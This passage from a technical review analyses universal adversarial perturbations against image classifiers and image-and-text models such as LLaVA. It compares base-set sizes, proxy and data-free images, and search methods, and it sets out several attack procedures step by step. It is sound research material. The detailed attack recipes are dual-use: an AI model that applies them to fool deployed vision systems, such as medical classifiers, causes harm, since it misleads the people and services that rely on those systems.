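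An ordinary universal perturbation cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 94.9% to 20.9%, but the effect varied widely between classes, and accuracy on birds did not fall at all. When each class had its own perturbation, computed from images of that class alone, accuracy in every class fell to about 10% or less. The dominant label of the ordinary perturbation may be "bird", in which case the perturbation can't make the network misclassify birds. A base set containing only birds forces the search to find another label. This explanation doesn't require the images of one class to share weaknesses that a mixed set hides.

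An attack from 2019 isolates what an attacker can do knowing the class but not the picture. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* removes a network's non-linear steps, which leaves a linear classifier with one weight vector uᵢ per class. The perturbation for class j is then

ε · sign(average of the other classes' uᵢ − uⱼ)

This formula needs no images. When each test image gets the pattern for its own class, the fooling rate on ImageNet networks is between 34% and 51%.

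This formula came from two changes to a single-image attack, each tested on VGG-16. The original attack used the gradient at the actual picture to move towards the nearest other class, and it fooled the network 99.4% of the time. Moving towards the average of all other classes instead still fooled it 96.2% of the time. Replacing the gradient at the picture with the weights of the linear network, which are the same for every picture, lowered the rate to 46.0%. Most of the attack's strength therefore depended on the particular picture rather than the choice of destination. However, the second change also removes the non-linear parts of the network, so the fall from 96.2% overstates what an attacker loses by not seeing the picture. An average of real gradients over many images of the class would probably work better than the linear weights.

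#### Telling similar images apart

In all these attacks a narrow set of images is no great obstacle. It becomes one when a perturbation has to treat the images differently. Li and colleagues, whose single frame makes image-and-text models give a different chosen answer for each kind of picture, offer a simple bound. Write φ(x) for the numbers that the model's image encoder produces, and L for the most by which it can stretch the distance between two pictures. Adding the same δ to pictures xᵢ and xⱼ leaves the difference between them unchanged, so

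‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xⱼ + δ)‖ ≤ L · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

If the two answers require outputs further apart than the right-hand side of the bound, no perturbation can produce both. The task gets harder as the pictures get closer, and two frames from the same dashboard camera can be very close. The bound is more useful for explaining why the task is hard than as a practical limit, because L is large for an ordinary network, as the existence of adversarial perturbations shows. Li and colleagues call their analysis qualitative. The same reasoning applies to class-discriminative attacks, where the perturbation has to change the label of one picture but not that of a similar one.

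### Larger sets and newer models

Since 2025, researchers who vary the base set have mostly varied its size and measured success on unseen images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* compares base sets of 500 and 10,000 images on five convolutional networks. The table gives the plain gradient method's fooling rates (%) on the ImageNet validation set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

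| Network | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.2 | 96.3 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | 92.8 |
| VGG-19 | 65.5 | 92.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 55.4 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 90.3 |

More images help on every network, by 7 to 71 points. In the relabelling test, however, larger sets gave lower scores.

The large gain on ResNet-152 may come as much from a longer search as from the extra images. The paper's standard settings are 20 passes with batches of 125, which makes 1,600 steps with 10,000 images. If the researchers also used 20 passes for the 500-image set, as they appear to have done, that search had only 80 steps, and ResNet-152 may have needed more. Results for the paper's own method, which does extra work at each step, partly support this explanation, because moving from 500 images to 10,000 improved it by only 1 to 9 points across the five networks. In a further test with perturbations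 computed on VGG-19, the average fooling rate over all five networks levelled off once the base set passed a certain size.

The largest gap in this evidence is for vision transformers. The same paper computed perturbations on four of them (two sizes each of ViT and DeiT) and tested those perturbations on convolutional networks, but it did not vary the number of images. No published experiment appears to have varied K, or compared random images with images from a single class, on a transformer classifier.

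The nearest substitute is the experiment by Li and colleagues with 10 to 50 images, since all three of their models process images through a vision transformer. Besides the frame, they tried four small patches in the corners of the image. With these patches on LLaVA, success on new images rose from 45% with 10 base images to 75% with 20 and 88% with 50, while success on the base images fell from 100% to 90%. With the frame, success on new images was 10% with 10 base images, so how badly a perturbation overfits to a small set depends on where the attacker may change the image.

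They also varied how many different answers one perturbation had to produce, each tied to its own class of image. On LLaVA, with the six-pixel frame, success on new images was 85% for two classes, 64% for four, 58% for six and 41% for eight. Adding classes makes the base set more varied but also requires the same frame to produce more answers, and the two effects can't be separated in this experiment. Li and colleagues stress the importance of diverse images that cover the subject well, but their tests with 10 to 50 images varied only the number of images.

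## Base sets of unrelated or artificial images

Attackers often have no access to a network's training data, so researchers have tried base sets of unrelated photographs, blank images, noise, and images generated with the help of the network itself. Much of this work builds on *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), which measures how much an image and a perturbation each contribute to a network's output.

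### Image and perturbation in the logits

Zhang and colleagues run the classifier on an image a alone, on a perturbation b alone, and on their sum c = a + b. Each run gives a list of 1,000 logits, which they call L_a, L_b and L_c. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. For the image this is

r(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ(L_a) · σ(L_c))

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation across the 1,000 classes. A value of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the output.

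They checked the measure by adding together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases the correlations correctly identified that photograph.

The table gives the correlations for one photograph on each of three networks. In each cell, the first number is the sum's correlation with the photograph, and the second is its correlation with the added pattern.

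| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Single-image, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Single-image, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

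With a targeted universal perturbation, the sum follows the pattern and has almost no correlation with the photograph, except on AlexNet, where it follows the two almost equally. With a single-image perturbation, the sum still follows the photograph, although the label changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that images behave like noise to it, whereas the perturbation is usually described as the noise.

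The targeted rows exaggerate the contrast in two ways. First, outliers strongly affect a Pearson correlation, and a successful targeted perturbation gives one class a very high logit. If that logit were 100 for both the pattern and the sum, and their other 999 logits were unrelated with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation would be about 0.5. Second, the single-image attacks barely succeeded, giving the target class a probability of 7% to 12%, while the universal ones gave it almost 100%. The untargeted rows have neither problem. The winning class had a probability of 6% to 16% under the universal perturbations and 39% to 50% under the single-image ones, yet only the universal patterns correlated strongly with the sum. The contrast therefore seems real, though the published figures cover only a few photographs.

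Some photographs do not behave like noise. Zhang and colleagues added a "sea lion" perturbation to a picture of a pineapple, and VGG-19 still classified the sum as a pineapple with a probability of 99.9%. The sum had a correlation of 0.85 with the picture and 0.28 with the perturbation. The picture also dominated a photograph of a jeep when they added the two together. According to *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, images that resist universal perturbations tend to have more fine detail.

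### Dominating the output without describing the class

A shorter version of the analysis is titled *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The title doesn't contradict the low perturbation-only accuracy that Park and colleagues found for universal perturbations, because the two studies use "feature" differently. Benz and colleagues mean something in the input that the attacked network responds to, whereas a useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, must also predict the correct label on normal images. The logit correlations involve no correct labels and no second network, so they can't show whether a pattern is useful in that sense.

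The two measures rank the perturbations in opposite orders. The network responds to single-image perturbations on their own as it would to noise, yet a new classifier learns far more from them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single-image perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image. The relabelling test would detect these features because the new classifier trains on the combination, but running the perturbation through the network by itself would not.

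Even a simple checkerboard can influence a network. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* tested one with squares two pixels wide, which changes each pixel by a tenth of the full range. Nobody optimised it, and the only image information it could contain is the designers' knowledge that repeating patterns work well. Most networks classify the checkerboard on its own as "window screen", and adding it to photographs strongly affected the middle layers of VGG-16. Photographs of real window screens contain similar grids, so the pattern has some connection to the class, but a classifier trained on it would learn only that texture and nothing else that such photographs usually show.

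### Photographs from other collections

If images behave like noise, the attacker's choice of images should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing targeted perturbations on ImageNet and on images from three other collections, which they call proxy images. COCO and VOC show everyday objects, and Places365 shows scenes. The search took 1,000 gradient steps with batches of 32 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. It raised the target's logit on each image until it exceeded every other logit by 10, after which that image no longer influenced the search. They did not also push the other logits down, because that might have mixed features of other classes into the perturbation.

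The table gives the targeted success rates (%) on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes.

| Base set | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO | 47.2 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| VOC | 46.9 | 58.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Places365 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The proxy images did nearly as well as the original ones. The largest gap, seven points for Places365 on VGG-19, comes almost entirely from the target class "fig", where success fell from 74.4% with ImageNet to 24.3% with Places365. The average for the other seven classes was 71.2% with ImageNet and 70.3% with Places365. On four networks trained on CIFAR-100, the proxy sets came within about three points of the original images and were sometimes slightly better.

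Places365 is the most demanding of these tests because COCO and VOC contain many objects from ImageNet classes, such as dogs and cars. But all four collections consist of ordinary photographs with similar edges, textures and lighting.

The agreement also holds only for large base sets. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of images for VGG-16, with these targeted success rates (%):

| Base images | ImageNet | Places365 |
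|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 78.7 | 53.1 |
| 1,000 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| 10,000 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| All | 82.6 | 83.5 |

Ten ImageNet photographs produced a fairly strong perturbation, but ten photographs of scenes produced a useless one. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from the loss, because an image stops affecting the search once the target class's logit leads by 10. If a scene gives no ImageNet class a high logit, a weak pattern could satisfy the loss on all ten scenes, and the search would not strengthen it further. Among 1,000 scenes, some would contain prominent objects, so the search would continue. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since ten images are a small sample and the supplement gives only one result for each size.

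The search method also matters. The 2016 algorithm, which works with decision boundaries, had a fooling rate on GoogLeNet of 78.9% with ImageNet photographs and 28.2% with a proxy set, according to figures Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work. They see this as evidence that effective universal perturbations do not depend on the shape of the boundaries around particular images. The comparison alone can't establish that, because the two methods differ in much more than their use of boundaries.

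A base set can also come from the target dataset but cover only one class. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* computed untargeted perturbations using only photographs of quilts. These perturbations fooled the five networks on 78% to 93% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 90% to 97% for a base set drawn from all classes. The fooling rate dropped most on ResNet-152, from 90.2% to 77.6%.

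The choice of class did affect the dominant label. Quilts led to "candle", tow trucks to "dome", and plates of carbonara to "brain coral", and repeated runs with the same class mostly gave the same label. The researchers argue that the dominant label need not be a class that occupies a large region of pixel space, because such a region would not change with the base images. Their result rules out a single class that every search reaches, but several classes could still have large regions, with the base images determining which one the search reaches.

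### Natural photographs against medical classifiers

Medical images are a harder test, because they look nothing like everyday photographs and hospitals rarely release them. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) attacked networks that sort photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, retinal scans into four, and chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on medical images, a common procedure when medical data are scarce. Minagi and colleagues suspected that such networks change little during fine-tuning and would still respond to natural images in much the same way.

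A study of medical image classifiers compared perturbations computed from 100,000 photographs, taken from either ImageNet or Open Images, with perturbations computed from the medical training images. The perturbation's norm was 4% of the average image's norm for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. Untargeted perturbations from the photographs fooled an Inception V3 network on about 80% of the skin images, 40% to 60% of the retinal scans and 50% of the X-rays. These rates were well above those for random noise but below those for perturbations from medical images.

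The X-ray result arose because the network assigned about 80% of the natural photographs to "pneumonia". An untargeted search changes the most labels by moving this large group to "normal", so the resulting pattern made the network classify most X-rays as normal. Half of the test X-rays were normal to begin with, so the fooling rate could not rise much above 50%. The success of an untargeted attack therefore depends partly on which labels the network gives the base images. Minagi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do better by balancing those labels.

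Targeted attacks worked better. Minagi and colleagues tried two target classes for each kind of medical image on three networks, 18 combinations in all. Perturbations made from medical images succeeded on at least 97% of the test images in every combination, and those made from ImageNet photographs succeeded on at least 86% in 13 of the 18. The exceptions included attacks with "pneumonia" as the target, which succeeded on 60% to 75%. The networks already gave most natural photographs that label, so the search had little left to improve, but this does not explain the other failures. With "melanoma" as the target, success on VGG-16 was 10.5%, hardly more than the 8.8% for random noise, although it was 96% or more on the other two networks.

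To find out how much the ImageNet training contributed, the researchers trained Inception V3 from random weights on medical images alone. They attacked these networks with twice the earlier budget and obtained the following fooling rates (%).

| Base set | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7 | 74.5 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0 | 75.3 | 22.2 |
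| Random noise, no base set | 7.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

Natural photographs were now much worse than medical images for skin lesions and X-rays, even with the larger budget. Part of their earlier success probably came from features that the networks had kept from ImageNet. But the photographs still did far better than noise and matched the medical images on retinal scans, so some of the directions found with them do not depend on training the network on natural photographs.

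### White images, noise and generated images

An attacker without any photographs could compute the perturbation from blank images or noise. Zhang and colleagues tried both on VGG-19 with "sea lion" as the target class. White images gave a fooling rate of 37.0% and a targeted success rate of 0.1%, and Gaussian noise gave 33.5% and 0.0%. COCO photographs gave 92.7% and 72.3%.

The two attacks failed in different ways. The pattern computed on white images looked much like the successful ones, and the network classified it as a sea lion when shown it by itself. It stopped working when the researchers added it to photographs, presumably because the white images had contained no features for it to override. The pattern computed on noise had stripes, and the network classified it as a zebra.

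These failures limit the claim that images behave like noise. A photograph may have little effect on the final logits, but noise cannot replace photographs during the search for a perturbation. Photographs contain objects and textures that raise the logits of other classes, and the perturbation has to be strong enough to overcome this effect.

Methods for attacking without real images mostly avoid a target class. The earliest, *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), uses no images of any kind. It feeds the perturbation to the network by itself and adjusts it to produce the largest possible activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, in several layers at once. The idea is that these spurious activations will swamp those from a real image. A later version adds random inputs z, and the attacker maximises the average of

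Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + δ)‖₂

over z, where Aᵢ gives the activations of layer i. The logarithm prevents layers with large activations from dominating the sum, because a 10% increase counts equally in every layer. *Fast Feature Fool* fooled VGG-16 on 47% of the validation images, compared with 78% for the 2016 algorithm with 10,000 photographs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) notes that its patterns also fooled networks trained on different datasets.

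*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) generated the missing images from the network itself, optimising artificial pictures until the network assigned them to chosen classes. These pictures, called class impressions, were the base set for training a second network to produce perturbations. The fooling rate on VGG-16 rose to 72%. According to *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, such pictures fit the network that produced them too closely, so the perturbations often transfer poorly.

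Other researchers returned to images that can be made without a network, but chose ones that resemble photographs more than Gaussian noise does. Artificial jigsaw patterns share some of the statistics of natural images but show no objects. TRM-UAP (2023), which combines such inputs with a refined activation loss, achieved an average fooling rate of 86% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The 2016 algorithm averaged slightly less, 82%, using real photographs on the same networks except for CaffeNet in place of AlexNet. Comparisons across papers are rough, however. For the same data-free method, GD-UAP, Zhang and colleagues list a fooling rate of 63% on VGG-16, while the 2025 paper on the pseudo-semantic prior lists 90%.

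### The pseudo-semantic prior

The 2025 method uses the unfinished perturbation as its own source of images. Its authors noticed that different parts of a universal perturbation resemble different classes. DenseNet-121 classified one whole pattern as "safe", but it classified enlarged pieces of that pattern as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". A single perturbation could therefore supply a varied base set. The search works as follows:

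1. Begin with a random δ within an ℓ∞ budget of 10.
2. Draw random noise z and add the current δ. This sum is the "pseudo-semantic prior".
3. Cut ten random regions out of the sum and enlarge each to full size. These "semantic samples" are the base images for this step.
4. Add δ to every sample, then apply a slight rotation, a change of scale, or a shuffle of the picture's four quarters.
5. Compare the network's output for each transformed sample with and without δ. Give more weight to samples whose output hardly changes, since δ does not yet work on them.
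6. Move δ so as to increase the weighted activations in the chosen layers, and cut it back to the budget.
7. Repeat with new noise and new regions, for up to 10,000 steps.

The base set changes with δ. New shapes in the pattern also appear in the samples, so δ then has to work on images that contain them.

The published formula for the weights cannot work exactly as described. For each sample n it uses log(wₙ‖A‖), which equals log wₙ + log ‖A‖. If the weight is fixed during the search, log wₙ does not depend on the perturbation δ, so the weight has no effect on the gradient. The experiments do show an effect, so the code may combine the samples differently, for example by taking one norm over all of them.

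The next table compares fooling rates (%) with those of Liu and colleagues' method, which uses real photographs. The "other networks" columns give the average rate over the four networks that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. The averages in the paper also include the source network.

| Source network | Source, generated images | Source, real images | Other networks, generated | Other networks, real |
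|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.8 | 97.4 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| VGG-16 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| VGG-19 | 94.7 | 97.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.4 | 92.1 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

Real photographs did better on every source network, by 2 to 11 points. On other networks, the generated images did better for four of the five sources, by up to 13 points. The two methods also differ in their loss, and only one uses rotations, scaling and shuffling, so generated images are not necessarily the better base set for transfer. A fair comparison would use photographs instead of the semantic samples in the 2025 procedure, but the paper does not test this.

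The paper compares generated samples with plain noise. On ResNet-152, the samples alone gave a higher fooling rate than noise, and the transformations helped only when the images had structure to transform. Applying the transformations to noise made two earlier data-free methods worse, but both methods improved when the researchers replaced the noise with semantic samples. This is fairly good evidence that structure in the base images matters even when they show no real object.

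The attack still depends partly on real data. The researchers tuned it on 1,000 ImageNet training images, although the search for δ does not use them. They also chose a setting that affects the weights separately for each network. Using the same value for all five networks lowered the average result by at most 2.4 points, so the results do not depend much on that choice.

Among newer architectures, the method fooled ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, on 86.6% of images, but DeiT3, a vision transformer, on only 9.5%. The perturbation computed on DeiT3 fooled the five older networks on 43% of images on average. The researchers attribute the low rate on DeiT3 to a loss designed for convolutional layers. This seems likely, since a poor base set alone would not explain why the same perturbation works so much better on other networks.

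Targeted attacks without real images failed on VGG-19 in 2020, but the approach has since been used to protect pictures from editing. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal perturbation that people could add to their own pictures to stop others from altering them with diffusion models, which generate and edit images. The perturbation replaces what the model detects in a picture with the content of a single target image. Its data-free version uses Gaussian noise or jigsaw patterns as the base set. The researchers report that this version still protects a variety of pictures, though using real photographs instead can make the effect stronger and more consistent.

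## Getting more from the same images: batch size and search method

Recent results suggest that, for an attacker with only 500 photographs, a better method of searching for a perturbation can help as much as another 9,500 photographs. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed one such method, stochastic gradient aggregation, which changes only how the gradient method combines the gradients of different base images.

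### How small batches waste information

The base set is all the images the attacker has, and a batch is the subset used in a single step. With 10,000 base images and batches of 250, one pass through the base set takes 40 steps. The gradient of a small batch depends heavily on which images are in it, so successive steps often point in quite different directions.

This would matter less if the differences averaged out. Under an ℓ∞ budget, however, the usual sign step discards the gradient's magnitudes. Liu and colleagues illustrate the cost with four entries from two successive gradients:

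| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

At pixel 4, taking the signs turns +0.70 and −0.01 into +1 and −1, which cancel, although the first is 70 times as strong. Pixel 1 loses a gradient of 1.00 in the same way. Only the two pixels with weaker gradients change. If the attacker added the gradients before taking the signs, all four pixels would change.

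Liu and colleagues found that larger batches gave gradients that agreed better from one step to the next. The average fooling rate over five networks rose with batch size up to a point, then fell. They attribute the fall to perturbations overfitting the base images, because large batches lack the random variation that helps a search leave such solutions. A simpler explanation is that the search took too few steps with the largest batches. Their plots show fewer signed steps for larger batches, as expected if the number of passes through the images was fixed. Twenty passes through 10,000 images take 800 steps with batches of 250, but only 200 with batches of 1,000.

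### Trial steps before each real step

Stochastic gradient aggregation keeps the small batches but adds up their gradients before a real step. For VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 it works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a copy of the current δ.
2. Draw 10 of those images at random and compute their average gradient at the copy.
3. Move the copy one signed step, and add the gradient, with its magnitudes, to a running total.
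4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 100 trial steps.
5. Throw the copy away. Move the real δ one step according to the signs of the total, and cut it back to the budget.

Each real step needs 1,000 image gradients instead of 250, so the gain could come from extra computation alone. To check this, Liu and colleagues ran the same trial steps on VGG-16 but kept the moved copy as the new δ. The fooling rate was clearly lower, which is good evidence that adding the gradients before taking their signs matters.

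With 10,000 base images, aggregation with momentum achieved an average fooling rate of 95.9% on the validation set over five source networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 algorithm. Aggregation accounts for only a small part of that gap. The plain gradient method already averaged 92.8% in the same experiments. Adding aggregation alone raised this to 95.3%, and adding momentum alone raised it to 95.2%. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one before taking the sign. The similar gains make sense, since both techniques combine gradients before discarding their magnitudes.

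The benefit was larger on the four networks not used in the search. Without momentum, aggregation raised their average fooling rate by 5 to 6.5 percentage points for each source network. For perturbations computed on VGG-16, the average rose from 54.2% to 60.7%.

Aggregation helped most when images were scarce. With 500 base images, the average fooling rate on the source networks rose from 63.0% to 78.6%. AlexNet gained less than two points because the plain method already fooled it on 92% of images, but ResNet-152 rose from 23.4% to 52.1%.

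### Searching against altered images and networks

A year earlier, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) had introduced AT-UAP, a search method that slightly alters each image before an update to make the network more certain of the image's label. The perturbation then has to overcome stronger evidence for that label than the original photograph contained.

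They argue that a perturbation computed from a limited number of images still contains non-robust features, which the altered images help remove. Their evidence is logit correlations, which, as noted earlier, do not show whether a perturbation contains anything about the real classes. Choosing the alterations carefully also added little when they used ImageNet training images. Random noise of the same size gave an average fooling rate of 93.1%, compared with 94.9% for the full method.

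Dynamic maximin optimisation, the method of *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, alters the network as well. A perturbation can depend on the exact weights of its source network just as it can depend on the details of its base images. The attacker therefore looks for a δ that maximises the average of

loss(f_θ\*(x\* + δ), y)

where y is the network's label for the original image x. The altered weights θ\* and image x\* are those that make loss(f_θ\*(x\*), y) as small as possible while staying within a distance ρ of the original weights and r of the original image. Finding the best pair for every image would take too much memory, so the method uses one set of altered weights per batch:

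1. Take a batch of 125 images and the original weights.
2. Move the weights ten small steps that lower the loss on the unperturbed images.
3. With these weights fixed, move each image ten steps that lower its loss further.
4. Add δ to the altered images, run them through the altered network, and change δ to raise the loss.
5. Cut δ back to the budget, discard the altered weights and images, and go on to the next batch.

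The limits ρ and r start small and grow over 20 passes, so the task gets harder gradually. In tests with 500 images, growing limits worked better than fixed ones, and altering both weights and images worked better than altering either alone. The order of the steps also mattered, since alternating between one step on the weights and one on the images did worse than altering nothing, despite using just as many adjustment steps. The researchers had expected the weights to need real photographs, because fitting them to altered images can pull the network away from the normal data.

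The next table shows averages of the paper's fooling rates (%). The source columns cover five networks, each attacked with the perturbation made for it. The other columns cover the 20 pairs in which the source and target networks differ.

| Search method | Source, 500 images | Source, 10,000 | Other networks, 500 images | Other networks, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 27.1 | 69.4 | 19.8 | 39.8 |
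| Plain gradient method | 60.4 | 91.7 | 32.2 | 56.1 |
| Gradient aggregation | 77.9 | 94.5 | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| AT-UAP | 86.6 | 94.7 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic maximin | 92.3 | 95.9 | 59.4 | 64.3 |

Increasing the number of images from 500 to 10,000 adds 42 points on the source networks for the 2016 algorithm, 31 for the plain gradient method and less than 4 for dynamic maximin optimisation. With 500 images, maximin optimisation does slightly better than the plain gradient method with 10,000, both on the source networks and on others. However, it takes about 141 minutes on VGG-16, compared with 28 for the plain method.

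The method also helped when the source was a vision transformer. Perturbations computed on four transformers fooled the five convolutional networks on 40% to 55% of images on average, depending on the source. These rates were 7 to 22 percentage points higher than with the plain gradient method.

Altering one network is a substitute for using several, and it takes less compute. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) used several separately trained models. This improved transfer but weakened the perturbation's peak effect on any single model. The paper's explanation is that the models' gradients conflict, which keeps the perturbation from specialising in any one model. The maximin search showed no such trade-off on average, probably because its altered networks stay close to the original.

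### What a poor result with few images means

A low fooling rate on unseen images can mean that a small base set contains too little information about other images, or that the search failed to find a good perturbation. Measuring the fooling rate on the base images would help to distinguish these explanations. If that rate is high, the perturbation has overfitted, and if it is also low, the search has failed even on its own images. The tables that compare 500 and 10,000 ImageNet images give only the rate on unseen images, so either explanation remains possible.

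An experiment that used AlexNet and VGG-16 together as source networks suggests that the search itself often fails. With 500 images, adding momentum to the plain gradient method raised the average fooling rate over six networks from 37.2% to 54.3%. With 10,000 images, the same change added less than two points. Momentum adds no information about images, so the plain search had been using the 500 images badly. As noted earlier, it may have taken only 80 steps. *LAMP* (2026), which computes universal perturbations for models that take several images at once, reports that success changed little after 20 passes. A comparison of base sets needs the same check on search length for each set.

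Results for the same method also vary between papers. With 10,000 images, the 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of images in the original study, 74.5% when Liu and colleagues tested it, and 55.0% in the maximin paper. The first row of the table therefore understates what that algorithm can do. With 500 images, the plain gradient method reached 41.7% on GoogLeNet in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 55.4% in the maximin paper. Many reported differences between base sets are smaller than this 13.7-point gap.

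The gap between the plain gradient method and the maximin search is widest on ResNet-152, where, with 500 images, the gradient method reached a fooling rate of 18.9% and the maximin search reached 83.9%. The 500 images were therefore enough to produce a strong perturbation, but the gradient method didn't find it. The same failure may explain the low fooling rates that Kuvshinova and colleagues got from the gradient method with 256 images.

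The relabelling results of Park and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. Their series from one image to 256 used an ℓ2 budget. Searches under that budget normally keep the gradient's magnitudes, so signs would not cancel as in the toy example. Groups of up to 128 images also fit into one batch, so a search could use every image at every step, which rules out disagreement between batches. A poor search could still have affected the scores in some other way, and nobody appears to have repeated the series with a maximin search. Such a search might raise the fooling rate without helping a new classifier learn any more about the real classes.

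Changing the batch can also help a search that uses no gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines the most successful ones and adds random changes. It switches to new images every few rounds to prevent overfitting. After 64 rounds, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of switching images.

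### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Liu and colleagues argue against very large batches because they expect them to produce perturbations at sharper peaks of the loss surface. This surface gives the average loss over the base images for every possible perturbation, and it changes slightly with new images or a different network. After a small shift, a perturbation on a broad plateau would keep most of its loss, while one on a narrow peak could lose a great deal. Liu and colleagues take the idea from research on training networks and do not measure the flatness of their own perturbations.

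Even in training, the evidence that flat solutions generalise better is mixed. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (2020) cites experiments in which small batches led to flatter solutions and better results on new data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) cites a comparison of 40 measures in which one based on sharpness was the best predictor of generalisation. But other researchers found no strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation in large networks. The weights of many networks can also be rescaled without changing the outputs, for example by doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's. This can turn a flat solution into a sharp one that classifies every image as before.

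Rescaling the weights leaves the loss for every perturbed image unchanged, so the rescaling objection does not apply to flatness in pixel space. It does affect the maximin search, which limits how far the weights may move, because the same limit ρ can allow a large change in one version of a network and a small change in an equivalent one.

The evidence is more direct for single-image perturbations. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) ranked nine attacks by sharpness and by transfer. The rank correlations were between −0.87 and −1 on two source networks, so flatter perturbations tended to transfer better. But nine attacks is a small sample, and the attacks differ in more than flatness. A technique that stabilises the gradient could improve both flatness and transfer without one causing the other.

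Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, argue that flatness does not guarantee transfer. They put an upper limit on the average squared difference between the losses on the source and target networks. The limit has three parts:

- how much the two networks differ on unperturbed images
- the slope of the source network's log-probability for the correct label at the perturbed image
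- how fast that slope changes nearby

They measure flatness by slope. A point with no slope can still have strong curvature, as at a peak of sin(x²), so a small second part does not ensure a small total. The argument is correct for this definition of flatness, but most people would call a strongly curved peak sharp even though its slope is zero at the top. An upper limit also can't show that flat perturbations transfer badly.

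The attack that Fan and colleagues derive from their theory favours flatness over a wider region by penalising the slope at ten random points around the perturbed image. With ResNet-50 as the source, it fooled a vision transformer on 93.5% of images, compared with 62.6% for RAP, an earlier attack that also favours flatness. These results are therefore stronger evidence against measuring flatness at a single point than against flatness itself.

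The difference between the source and target networks is a more serious limit. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a guarantee in which flatness helps only if the source models are close enough to the targets. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) adds that an attacker has to keep the loss maximum high as well as flat. For example, slightly changing weak random noise makes little difference to the loss, but the noise fools networks on hardly any images.

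All these results on flatness concern single-image perturbations. The success of the maximin search is only indirect evidence that flatness helps universal perturbations generalise, because the search changes the weights and images to lower the loss computed without δ and does not look for the nearby changes that would weaken δ most. A direct test would compute universal perturbations from the same images with several batch sizes and an equal number of steps. If flatness explains why some generalise better, the perturbations that weaken least when a little noise is added to δ should also fool the most unseen images.

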